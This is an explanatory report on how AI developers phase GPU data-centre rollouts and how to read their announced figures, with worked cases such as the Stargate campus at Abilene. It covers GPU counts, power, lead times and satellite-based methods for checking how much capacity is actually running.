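# Planned and delivered GPU capacity: how AI developers phase their rollouts and how to forecast what will be running

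## What a GPU rollout is and what its announced figures count

A GPU rollout is the planned installation of a stated number of GPUs at one or more sites over time. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do the arithmetic when a company trains or runs an AI model. People in the industry often use the name for other AI accelerators too, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The largest rollouts involve hundreds of thousands of GPUs and cost tens of billions of dollars. Companies fill these sites over months or years, usually one building at a time.

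Companies describe these projects in several units and at several stages of completion, so the figures are easy to mix up. A well-documented case is the campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres for the AI developer OpenAI. A 2025 press report said the plan was for the campus to have 64,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by the end of 2026. It is not immediately clear what "64,000 GB200" meant, but the campus has since passed that number on any plausible reading, although its construction schedule slipped.

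### From the chip to the campus

The GPUs at Abilene belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia joins two of them to one general-purpose processor (a CPU) and calls the result a GB200 superchip. Each server sled holds two superchip boards, according to Lockwood's technical notes. Eighteen sleds and the switches that connect the GPUs make up a rack called the GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

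The rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites. Fans cannot remove heat this concentrated, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to chillers outside the building.

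Racks stand in data halls, and several halls make a building. A regulatory filing for the second building at Abilene lists four halls. A building there holds about 50,000 GPUs, so each hall has room for roughly 12,500, or about 175 racks. The campus has eight such buildings, powered by the grid, through substations, and by gas turbines on the site. One missing part can leave the rest idle. For example, racks can't run in a hall without working chillers, and a finished building may sit unused until its substation is ready.

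Different companies handle different parts of a rollout. At Abilene, the energy company Lancium owns the land and arranged the grid connection. Crusoe develops and builds the campus in a joint venture with the investors Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle, the cloud operator, buys and runs the chips, and OpenAI uses them as the tenant. The split varies by site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the programme's seven US locations, lists SoftBank as the future owner of the hardware at two and Oracle at the other five.

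Each company reports on its own part of the project, so "delivered" can describe an empty building or a working cluster. Vantage, which is building another Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has given a delivery date of late 2026 for its first building. Epoch AI notes that this is when Vantage will hand the finished building to its tenant, and that the data centre will not be fully operational by then. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight Abilene buildings had "been delivered to the customer". Oracle owns the chips there but does not run the buildings, so Epoch AI, in its running record of the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, takes the statement to mean that the GPUs are in place and ready to use.

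A delay at one company in this chain can delay the companies that depend on it. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents GPUs to AI developers, leases some of its data centres and owns others. In its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), it warned investors that its costs may fluctuate depending on when data centres start operating, including because of delays at sites it leases. An AI developer that rents from such a company can be delayed by a builder with which it has no contract.

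### The states between an announcement and a working GPU

A planned GPU passes through roughly six states.

- Announced: a company or government has said that it will build the capacity. It may have no land, permits, power or money yet.
- Contracted: someone has signed for it. A cloud company may have leased a building or secured power, or an AI developer may have agreed to rent the computing.
- Under construction: crews are clearing land, putting up buildings or fitting them out.
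- Energised: the building has a live electrical supply, which can happen months before its GPUs are ready.
- Installed: the racks stand in the hall.
- Delivered: the GPUs have power and cooling, and their user has them ready for work.

The order is not strict. Oracle began bringing racks to Abilene in June 2025, while fit-out work on the first building was due to run until September. A campus can have buildings in four or five of these states at once, so a single label rarely describes the whole site accurately. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reported that Crusoe had energised the first phase, that both of its buildings were online and that the site was already running early AI workloads. All of that can be true even if many of the halls still have no racks.

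Companies use different terms for these states, and some merge them. Crusoe (2025) reported a total of more than 1.6 gigawatts "under operations and construction", with a further pipeline of more than 10 gigawatts in development. Readers can't tell how much of the first figure was running. CoreWeave's reporting is more useful because it separates active power from contracted power. In its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the company reported about 590 megawatts active out of 2.9 gigawatts contracted, or about a fifth. By mid-2026, according to The Energy Mag, 1.5 of about 3.7 gigawatts were active, or about two fifths.

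Nebius, another AI cloud company, describes its power as active, contracted or connected. It ended 2025 with about 170 megawatts of active power, according to Parameter. A few months later it had more than 3.5 gigawatts contracted and expected 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt to be connected by the end of 2026, according to Converge Digest. "Connected" sounds closer to energised than to delivered, so a forecaster should be cautious about converting that target into a number of working GPUs.

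Most of the contracted power was not yet due, so these gaps don't measure lateness. But quoting contracted power as current capacity would have overstated that capacity by a factor of five for CoreWeave in late 2025, and by a factor of about twenty for Nebius.

People who forecast AI progress mostly want to know about the last state, working GPUs, because a developer can only train a model on GPUs that work when the training starts. Epoch AI estimated that xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs, and that the computing used for leading models grows about fivefold a year. After two years of that growth, a training run would need the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, or somewhat fewer if training runs get longer. The whole Abilene campus would supply about 40 percent of that. Whether a developer could attempt such a run in a particular year therefore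 depends on which buildings, at which sites, have working GPUs by then.

Forecasters usually get figures only for the first state. Announcements are free and frequent, but how a site's computing is divided among its users is often secret. Many announced totals also come without a schedule. When Epoch AI launched its *Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a public database of large sites, it complained that companies do not always make clear when each stage will arrive, which leaves people confused about a site's capacity at any given time.

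### Turning an announcement into something checkable

Data Center Dynamics, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that OpenAI and Oracle were expected to deploy 64,000 Nvidia GB200s at the Abilene site by the end of 2026, with 16,000 of them due by the end of summer 2025. To check later whether this happened, a forecaster has to settle the unit being counted, the state the chips must be in, the date, the site and the strength of the promise.

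The unit is the hardest to pin down and is discussed below. As for the state, the article used "deploy" for the total and "installed" for the first batch, and neither quite means delivered, because a GPU can be in its rack for weeks before OpenAI can use it. The end of 2026 is a clear date, but the end of summer could be 31 August or 22 September, a difference of three weeks on a target only months away. It also helps to record that the 64,000 included the 16,000. Phase sizes are sometimes running totals and sometimes additions, and adding up running totals counts the early phases twice.

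A forecast needs to state which buildings it counts as part of a site, because the boundary can be unclear. Stargate covers both the Abilene campus and the site Vantage is building in Shackelford County, which begins just across the county line from the campus. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 megawatts with Crusoe. Epoch AI's database treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (within 10 kilometres, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Whether Microsoft's buildings belong with OpenAI's is debatable under such a rule. Epoch AI's record for Stargate Abilene includes only the original eight buildings.

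The 64,000 figure is a press account of a plan, which is a weaker commitment than a contract or even a public target. None of the companies confirmed it. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was working with Oracle on designing and delivering the data centre, and that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the computer. Oracle did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment.

Other announcements give a maximum. Crusoe wrote that each building was designed to operate "up to" 50,000 units, which states the building's capacity without committing anyone to fill it. Nebius has described its Pennsylvania site as "up to 1.2 GW" and its Finnish site as a planned deployment of 310 megawatts. Only the Finnish figure is an amount the company intends to install. Options, which are rights to expand that the holder may never use, should also be counted separately, because adding maximums and options to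 firm orders produces a total that no company has promised.

With those choices made, the Abilene plan becomes a claim such as "on 31 December 2026, at least 64,000 Blackwell GPUs are installed and available to OpenAI in the eight Crusoe buildings at Abilene." Two people with the same evidence should be able to agree on whether that is true. They might still disagree about whether Bloomberg's sources meant the same thing, because it is unclear which unit the sources were counting.

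### What "GB200" counts

In Nvidia's specification, a GB200 is a superchip with two GPUs, so 64,000 GB200s contain 128,000 GPUs. But people in the industry often use "GB200" to mean one of those GPUs, which would make the total 64,000. The name can also loosely refer to a GB200 NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs, so 64,000 racks would contain 4.6 million. Counting dies as GPUs would double the total by accident, because each Blackwell GPU consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies, according to Nvidia's technical documentation, which makes four per superchip.

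The per-building figures show how this confusion spreads from announcements to news reports. In March 2025, Crusoe announced "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" per building. Taken literally, that means 50,000 racks, or 3.6 million GPUs, and Converge Digest reported up to 50,000 "NVL72 systems" per building. An earlier article, Commercial Property Executive's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas*, had put the capacity at up to 100,000 GPUs per building. That matches 50,000 superchips with two GPUs each, although the earlier figure may have been for a different design.

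Power limits indicate that the 50,000 are single GPUs, not racks or superchips. At more than 100 kilowatts each, 50,000 racks would need over 5 gigawatts in a single building, more than four times the advertised supply of the entire campus. A rack drawing 100 kilowatts uses about 1.4 kilowatts for each of its 72 GPUs, so the 100,000 GPUs in 50,000 superchips would need at least 139 megawatts for the racks alone. One Abilene building has 103 megawatts available for computing equipment, which is enough for 50,000 GPUs but not 100,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* likewise notes that when industry sources mention something like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

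The same check is less decisive for the 64,000. It rules out racks, which would need more than 6 gigawatts, an impossible amount at that site. But the eight-building campus has room for either 64,000 GPUs, which would fill one building and part of a second, or 128,000, which would fill two and a half. Industry habit suggests the smaller number and Nvidia's product name the larger, and nothing in the article settles the question. A forecaster in 2025 would have done best to keep both readings, with more weight on the smaller, and to check whether the choice changed the forecast.

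### Two kinds of power, and dollars

Developers often give the size of a site in megawatts, which avoids the GB200 problem and brings in another. IT power is the electrical power available to servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI converts one into the other with a simple product:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. For two buildings at Abilene, its database lists 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of facility power, which is 40 percent more, and a newspaper could correctly report either figure. Vantage says its Shackelford campus has 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that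 this means about 2 gigawatts of facility power, given the hot Texas summers and a cooling system that does not evaporate water.

A single document can give both IT power and facility power. Crusoe's March 2025 announcement gave "200+ megawatts" for the first two buildings and 1.2 gigawatts for all eight, although four times 200 megawatts is only 800. The first figure is probably IT power and the second facility power, since Oracle's later figure of 618 megawatts for six buildings works out at exactly 103 megawatts of IT power for each. It is possible but less likely that the six later buildings use much more power than the first two. Anyone who compared the two figures directly would have concluded that the first phase was a sixth of the campus, when it was a quarter.

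Neither figure measures how much electricity a site uses. According to Epoch AI, average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Dollar totals are worse than megawatts for this purpose. The $500 billion for Stargate came with a four-year period and an aim of five to ten campuses, but no yearly amounts. The total also doesn't determine the project's final size. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, $500 billion would buy almost 17 gigawatts, while the seven US sites add up to a little over 9.

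It is also often unclear what the money covers. Converge Digest gives the Abilene joint venture as $15 billion, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the same eight buildings at $31.2 billion. Epoch AI's figure includes the chips, which make up about two thirds of the cost of such a site, and the joint venture's figure presumably leaves them out. Sales backlogs are also hard to interpret, because the total doesn't show how quickly the contracts will turn into running GPUs. *CoreWeave's earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* (Gerut, 2025) covers a quarter in which the company's actual revenue was $1.4 billion. The backlog is real business, but it could take many years to deliver.

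### One building, converted

Analysts compare sites with different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI bases this on each chip's fastest rated speed for 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in training. Because chips differ, sites can rank differently by power than by H100-equivalents. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 megawatts to 824) but fewer H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's figures (818,000 to 1,019,000).

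One Abilene building has about 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 127,000 H100s, and 103 megawatts of IT power. The IT power comes to 2.06 kilowatts per GPU, which is more than the chip itself draws because it includes each GPU's share of the CPUs, switches and storage. Epoch AI assumes IT power is 1.14 times the power of the AI servers, so the servers account for about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, or 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of "over 100 kilowatts" for such a rack.

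Dividing 127,000 by 50,000 gives 2.54 H100-equivalents per GPU, which is close to the ratio of the chips' rated speeds. Nvidia rates the two-GPU superchip at 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or 10 quadrillion per GPU, and the H100 at 3.958 quadrillion, a ratio of 2.53. At that ratio, 50,000 GPUs equal a little over 126,000 H100s, slightly short of 127,000. Both ratings assume sparsity, a technique that doubles the nominal speed. Epoch AI halves both, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

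The missing thousand comes from rounding. Epoch AI's database lists 100,800 GPUs for the third and fourth buildings together, or 50,400 each (700 racks of 72). Multiplying 50,400 by the unrounded ratio gives 127,337, which is exactly Epoch AI's figure for a building. The third and fourth buildings probably contain the B300, a slightly later Blackwell chip that draws a bit more power, but Epoch AI gives it the same 8-bit rating, so the conversion still holds.

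| | One GPU | One building | Eight buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell GPUs | 1 | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| IT power | 2.06 kW | 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Facility power, at 1.4 times IT power | 2.9 kW | 144 MW | 1,154 MW |
| H100-equivalents | about 2.5 | 127,000 | 1,019,000 |

H100-equivalents measure peak speed, and the useful work that a cluster does is lower, for reasons of reliability and utilisation.

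Crusoe's advertised 1.2 gigawatts is 46 percent above the 824 megawatts of IT power, slightly more than the usual 40 percent. Epoch AI found six sources for the facility power of one building, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. That makes 1,176 megawatts for the campus, which rounds to 1.2 gigawatts. The advertised number is also the size of Lancium's grid connection, which a developer has good reason to make a little larger than the load.

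It is a mistake to divide the advertised power by the IT power of one GPU, which gives about 580,000 GPUs, some 180,000 more than the buildings hold. Two errors together can also produce a plausible figure. Someone who assumed 100,000 GPUs per building and mistook the 1.2 gigawatts for IT power would calculate 1.5 kilowatts per GPU. That is just above the minimum for a rack, so they might well conclude that the campus would have 800,000 GPUs.

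## How developers divide a rollout into phases

Developers split a large campus into phases for both physical and financial reasons. Each phase has its own size and due date, and the first GPUs may be running a year or more before the last building is ready.

### Why capacity arrives in blocks

Electrical equipment comes in fixed sizes. In *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) put the output of gas turbines suited to fast on-site construction at roughly 30 to 60 megawatts each, and that of gas engines at 5 to 18 megawatts. Their example plant has six turbines and 20 engines and produces 340 megawatts, enough in principle for two Abilene-sized buildings but not three. The grid connection in their design uses 300-megavolt-ampere transformers, so its capacity grows in steps of up to 300 megawatts.

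Electricity contracts also give developers a reason to build in phases, because many utilities charge large customers for power they reserve but don't use. A survey of utilities' terms for very large customers by EUCI, a training company for the power industry, found an average minimum bill of 80 percent of the contracted power and an average of four years to reach full service. Under an 80 percent minimum, a developer that reserved a gigawatt from the first day but had 200 megawatts running would pay for 800 megawatts. E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026) also warns of high costs during the ramp-up. Developers can avoid much of this cost by agreeing a ramp that follows their phases. In Virginia, according to the Thomas Jefferson Institute's *The SCC Decides*, contracts signed from 2027 can include a ramp of up to four years, with a minimum of 20 percent a year.

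Lenders often finance only part of a campus. DataBank, a data-centre company, plans eight buildings at Red Oak, Texas, and has borrowed $2 billion for the first three, which all have tenants already, according to Bisnow's *DataBank Secures $2B Construction Loan For Red Oak Data Centers*. Two are due in 2028 and the other earlier. Lenders may also want the companies behind a project to guarantee the debt until the project meets completion and performance milestones, as Morgan Lewis' *Project Finance in the Data Center Sector* (2026) explains. After that, lenders rely on the project's income for repayment.

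Loans for the GPUs themselves can work similarly. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes a $3.1 billion loan, signed in May 2026, for servers the company needs for particular customers. CoreWeave can draw the money in parts until September. It pays 0.5 percent a year on what it hasn't drawn and about 4.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate on what it has, so it saves money by borrowing only as the servers arrive.

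Chips also improve during a rollout. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) compares clusters of two Nvidia generations within the same power budget. The GB200 cluster had 1.9 times the throughput of the H100 cluster with about a fifth fewer GPUs. A developer that ordered every chip at the start would miss gains like this in its later buildings.

### Investing in steps

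The other reason for caution is that nobody knows how much computing customers will pay for in three years. Epoch AI argued in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, that this uncertainty will make investors scale up in steps. Even an investor who believes that a thousandfold increase in computing would pay off risks ruin by funding it all at once. It is safer to grow tenfold, sell the resulting products and look at the returns before deciding on the next tenfold increase.

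Lead time is the interval between planning a project and using the result. Epoch AI estimated that it grows with the size of the investment, because larger investments face constraints that take longer to resolve.

| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
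| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Increasing investment from $30 million to $300 billion adds four to five years of lead time, or about a year for each tenfold increase. Investors then wait longer to learn whether the last increase paid off, which delays the next one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing stock was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

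That five-year delay seems to depend heavily on letting the delays accumulate, presumably because each decision has to wait for the one before. Going from $15 billion to a trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would explain only about two of the five years. The essay is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but in a closing caveat the baseline is eight months and four is plausible.

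Later evidence is mixed. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) tracked 138 US projects with satellite images and found that large campuses went up as fast as small ones, with a median build time five months shorter than older figures. This is evidence against the idea that larger projects take longer to build, but 94 percent of the sample were large campuses, which leaves few small projects for comparison. SynMax also measures build time from when crews clear the land, so it excludes any earlier wait for permits or power. *Largest AI Data Center*, a later Epoch AI analysis, puts the doubling time for the computing capacity of the largest single site at seven months from August 2024 to April 2028. That is more than threefold growth a year, though the later part of the trend relies on sites that don't exist yet.

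The claim that developers decide in steps looks sounder than the estimate of a year per tenfold increase. Building in phases also weakens that estimate, because crews can work on several buildings in parallel. Epoch AI therefore chose the low end of its range for very large sites, though it noted that some developers may want to learn from the first building before starting the next.

### The path of one phase

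A phase begins with land, permits and a request for power. Permits can take days or years. Texas approved an on-site gas plant for Abilene six days after Crusoe applied, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. In New Jersey, opponents have repeatedly blocked an air permit for a plant that would power a Nebius site.

Bizety's *AI Factory* (2025), a trade blog's overview, gives rough durations for the steps that follow:

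- Design and financing: 6 months.
- Shell, power and cooling equipment: 16 to 30 months.
- Servers, network and testing: 3 to 6 months.

Done in sequence, these steps take between 25 and 42 months. Estimates of the building work vary, partly because sources use different start and end points. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone in most US markets, while Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites typical build times of 12 to 18 months. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

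The final phase is fairly short if everything needed is ready. Epoch AI allows 150 days by default between a finished roof and first operation, for interior fit-out, rack installation and network integration. It pushes the date back if cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then. Acceptance tests follow. The owner of an ordinary commercial building can declare it complete once people can occupy it. *A Customized Approach to Data Center Construction*, a post on the construction-law blog Gravel2Gavel, recommends treating a data centre as complete only when all its systems work together under a realistic load.

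Many of these steps overlap. A developer can order transformers while architects are still drawing the building, and buy GPUs while electricians are wiring the halls. The work therefore forms three parallel chains, and the slowest one sets the date:

phase date = latest of (building ready, power ready, chips on site) + installation and tests

Chip delivery rarely determines when a phase comes online if the developer orders in time. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes around half a year.

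Power usually takes the longest to arrange when a site depends on a new grid connection. The average US wait is four years, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported by Lovely. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 to 36 months for construction and 5 to 10 years for work on the grid. Its total lead times range from two and a half years in Dallas to seven in Virginia and ten in Amsterdam and Tokyo.

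Equipment shortages contribute to the wait. The law firm Foley & Lardner cites a 2025 survey in which large power transformers took 128 weeks on average to arrive. The biggest now take three to five years, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, and some suppliers of switchgear (the equipment that routes power and isolates faults) have effectively sold out through 2028.

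Suppose a developer starts a 30-month building on the day it requests a grid connection that will take four years. The building will sit empty for 18 months. Getting power six months early would bring the GPUs online six months sooner, but finishing the building six months early would only leave it empty for longer. If the developer instead installs its own generators within 24 months, the building will take longer than the power, and faster construction becomes worth paying for.

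### A schedule built around the wait for power

Ghosh and colleagues propose a schedule for sites that can't wait for the grid. In the first phase, at about 24 months, the data centre runs on gas turbines and batteries. In the second, at about 36 months, the developer installs and tests the main transformer and high-voltage breakers while the site still has no grid supply. The grid takes over at 48 to 60 months. The developer then keeps some turbines as backup and removes the rest, whose circuit breakers can feed additional buildings.

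| Equipment or connection | Lead time (months) | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Substation steel | 3–12 | first |
| Batteries with inverters | 9–15 | first |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 | first |
| High-voltage disconnect switches | 10–18 | second |
| High-voltage breakers | 12–57 | second |
| Main transformers | 36–52 | second |
| Grid connection | 48–60 | third |

These planning figures are approximate, and they leave almost no slack. A turbine that takes the full 24 months arrives on the day the first phase is due. Even the fastest transformer takes 36 months, which leaves no time in the second phase to install or test it. The schedule works only if the developer orders the slow equipment at or before the start and gets the fastest delivery times. A late transformer wouldn't stop the first phase, though, because that phase doesn't need one.

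### The developer's choices

A small first phase starts earning sooner and limits the loss if demand is lower than expected, but a large one spreads the cost of shared works, such as a substation or gas plant, over more GPUs. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modelled plants at a site in Colorado and found that the cost of energy from gas fell by $0.15 per kilowatt-hour as capacity rose from 1 to 320 megawatts, while solar power with batteries cost about the same per unit at any size. Meta has chosen a very large first phase for its Hyperion site in Louisiana, with 2 of the 5 gigawatts due by 2030, according to Quartz (2026). That may suit a company that will use the computing itself, but it leaves forecasters fewer intermediate dates to check.

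A developer that uses an existing building avoids most of the work on the shell. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that xAI put its Colossus cluster in a former Electrolux factory and had it working in 122 days, after hearing that it would take 24 months. But suitable factories are scarce, and the developer has to accept the size and location of whatever is available. Meta has installed GPUs in industrial tents while constructing permanent buildings beside them. One of these tent projects was the fastest in SynMax's data, although Meta's 11 projects were slower overall than the industry average. SynMax also considers the tents riskier to operate.

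The choice of power source affects the schedule most. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection has grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview. On-site gas can be faster, but the efficient combined-cycle turbines that utilities use also have waits of up to seven years. For its Abilene site, Crusoe instead bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines. Its chief executive said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview says $9 billion to $11 billion is typical for a building without chips.

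Despite the extra money spent on Abilene, Amazon's grid-powered campus in Indiana reached a gigawatt first, in March 2026, while Abilene's later buildings were behind schedule. Two sites are too few to show whether the extra spending saves time. Amazon may have found a place with spare grid capacity, and Crusoe built its first two buildings in a record 12 months. On-site gas also carries risks, including breakdowns and disputes over permits and pipelines.

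Many developers therefore want both. They can start on generators and connect to the grid later, or accept a limited grid supply at first. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) estimates that a site which accepts staged caps on its power could energise its first phase in 1 to 1.5 years, compared with 5 to 8 years for a connection that needs major grid works. These ranges come from policy and industry documents, and few sites have tested them. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that solar panels and batteries can also reduce the peak supply a site must request.

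A developer can install the chips that are available or hold space for the next generation. If a hall stands empty for a year and then receives chips with 1.9 times the throughput, it needs about 13 more months to match the total computation of a hall that started on time with the older chips. A developer is therefore usually better off filling each building as it becomes ready and leaving the chip order for later buildings open.

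Developers can also commit firmly to one phase and keep only an option on the next. OpenAI's decision not to take the Abilene expansion shows why this is useful. But transformers and turbines have to be ordered years ahead, so an optional phase with no equipment on order may be three or more years from having a working GPU, even if the land is ready.

### What earlier computing is worth

Newkirk and colleagues put a price on time. They compare ways of powering a data centre by adding the value of computing lost before the site opens to the cost of its energy:

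lost computing = idle GPUs × hours idle × rental price per GPU-hour

adjusted energy cost = (capital + running costs + lost computing) ÷ energy delivered

An H100 rents for $2.40 per hour, so leaving 100,000 of them idle loses $5.8 million in rental income a day, or about $2.1 billion a year. A site that size would draw roughly 100 megawatts on average. Even at $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, the cost of a solar system in West Texas with both costs and energy discounted at 7 percent a year, its electricity would cost about $240 million a year, or about one-ninth of the lost rental income.

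The study assumes that solar power with batteries takes 24 months to build, gas about four years including the wait for turbines, and a grid connection 2.5 to 5 years depending on the state. The grid is usually cheapest on energy cost alone. When the cost of computing lost while waiting for power is included, a solar system that distributes direct current (which avoids some conversion equipment) is cheapest at 85 percent of US locations. If gas takes only three years, solar is cheapest at about 55 percent of locations and gas at 35 percent.

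I would trust the direction of this result more than the percentages.

Newkirk and colleagues use waiting times for new power plants as a stand-in for those of data centres, assume that developers can get land without delay, and rely on direct-current equipment that is not yet common at this scale. They also leave out the cost of grid upgrades, an omission that favours the grid.

The $2.40 is also debatable. Newkirk and colleagues consider it a floor for companies that train leading models. But a developer that times its chip orders to match the building hasn't paid for the chips during a delay, so it loses only the profit on each GPU-hour. Solar and the grid break even at a median of $1.61, so if the true loss were $1 per GPU-hour, the grid would beat solar in at least half of the locations.

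The same price gives a rough value for phasing. Suppose a developer can deliver 100,000 GPUs either in four equal phases, at months 12, 15, 18 and 21, or all at month 21. The phased plan provides 450,000 more GPU-months, worth about $790 million in rent.

It also helps explain why developers pay so much for speed. The study's model site needs 131 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs, so a gigawatt would support about 760,000, with a rental value of about $16 billion a year. Crusoe's extra $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt would pay for itself if it brought the GPUs online six to eight months sooner. This estimate is generous because it counts all the rent as gain, but even if a GPU-hour were worth half as much, bringing the GPUs online a little over a year sooner would justify the expense.

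Spare time in the schedule is expensive for the same reason. Three extra months for 100,000 GPUs would cost about $525 million in rent if the developer used all three. Loans also set deadlines. From October 2026 at the latest, CoreWeave must keep the income that supports its $3.1 billion loan at or above 1.35 times the debt payments, which is hard when servers aren't yet bringing in revenue.

Developers tend to set dates that assume the building, the power and the chips will all be ready on time. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three would be is only 34 percent.

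## How to check how much capacity is running

Satellite images can't show the GPUs inside a data centre, so outside analysts work from what they can see around the building and what companies put on record. They usually find the site, date each stage of construction from images, estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, compare that estimate with substations, generators and permits, and then check the result against what the companies tell investors. Most of this shows only how many GPUs a site could run, and evidence that they are running is scarcer.

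### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI usually finds sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases. When it knows only the rough location, it searches images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon campus in Indiana.

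AI data centres have cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby. A similar building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Small sites can also be missed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an image classifier that missed four data centres, all under 10 megawatts, which is roughly the heat from 10,000 H100s.

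Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The missing sites don't affect a check of Abilene, but they make totals from the database incomplete.

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images for dating construction about every three days, clouds permitting. Each pixel is ten metres across, which is enough to see cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less, and commercial images that sharp can cost thousands of dollars each. Epoch AI has five high-resolution images of Abilene, so it can often date the installation of cooling equipment only to within a few months.

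The visible stages of construction are, in order, cleared land, foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding, and cooling and electrical equipment. The remaining work is indoors, and Epoch AI assumes by default that it ends 150 days after the roof is finished.

The 150-day default is only a rough guide. At Abilene, Building 4 had its roof by 26 September 2025, so the default would put its start no later than 23 February 2026. Epoch AI now estimates that it started in late May. Missing equipment explains part of the difference, because about a fifth of the chillers were not yet in place in mid-January.

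### Checking announcements at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists used dated images to check what Khazna Data Centers announced about its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A satellite image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it, which supports the claim that work had begun.

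The next milestone does not match the images well. Khazna reported in a press release on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground across the eastern part of the building. Crews could hardly have finished the foundations and put up the whole frame in the 18 days between the two. In an image from 22 August, the steel was only nearing completion and some of the foundation was still exposed. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

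The opening date also moved. Khazna first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025, six months after that announcement, it was promising an "initial project phase" in December 2026, about 15 months later than first planned. The whole site may be delayed longer, since the new date covers only that phase.

The later date was much more realistic. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the study, and December 2026 is 26 months after the announcement. Khazna published an overstated milestone and a more believable date in the same month, so one doubtful claim is not a reason to ignore a company's other statements. SynMax also used satellite images when it warned in 2026 of possible delays at about 40 percent of AI data-centre construction sites, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Analytics group signals possible delays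 at 40% of AI data center construction*.

### From cooling equipment to GPUs

Almost all the electricity that a GPU uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system limits how much computing a building can do. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's cooling capacity from features visible in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. Two formulas then lead to the number of chips:

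IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

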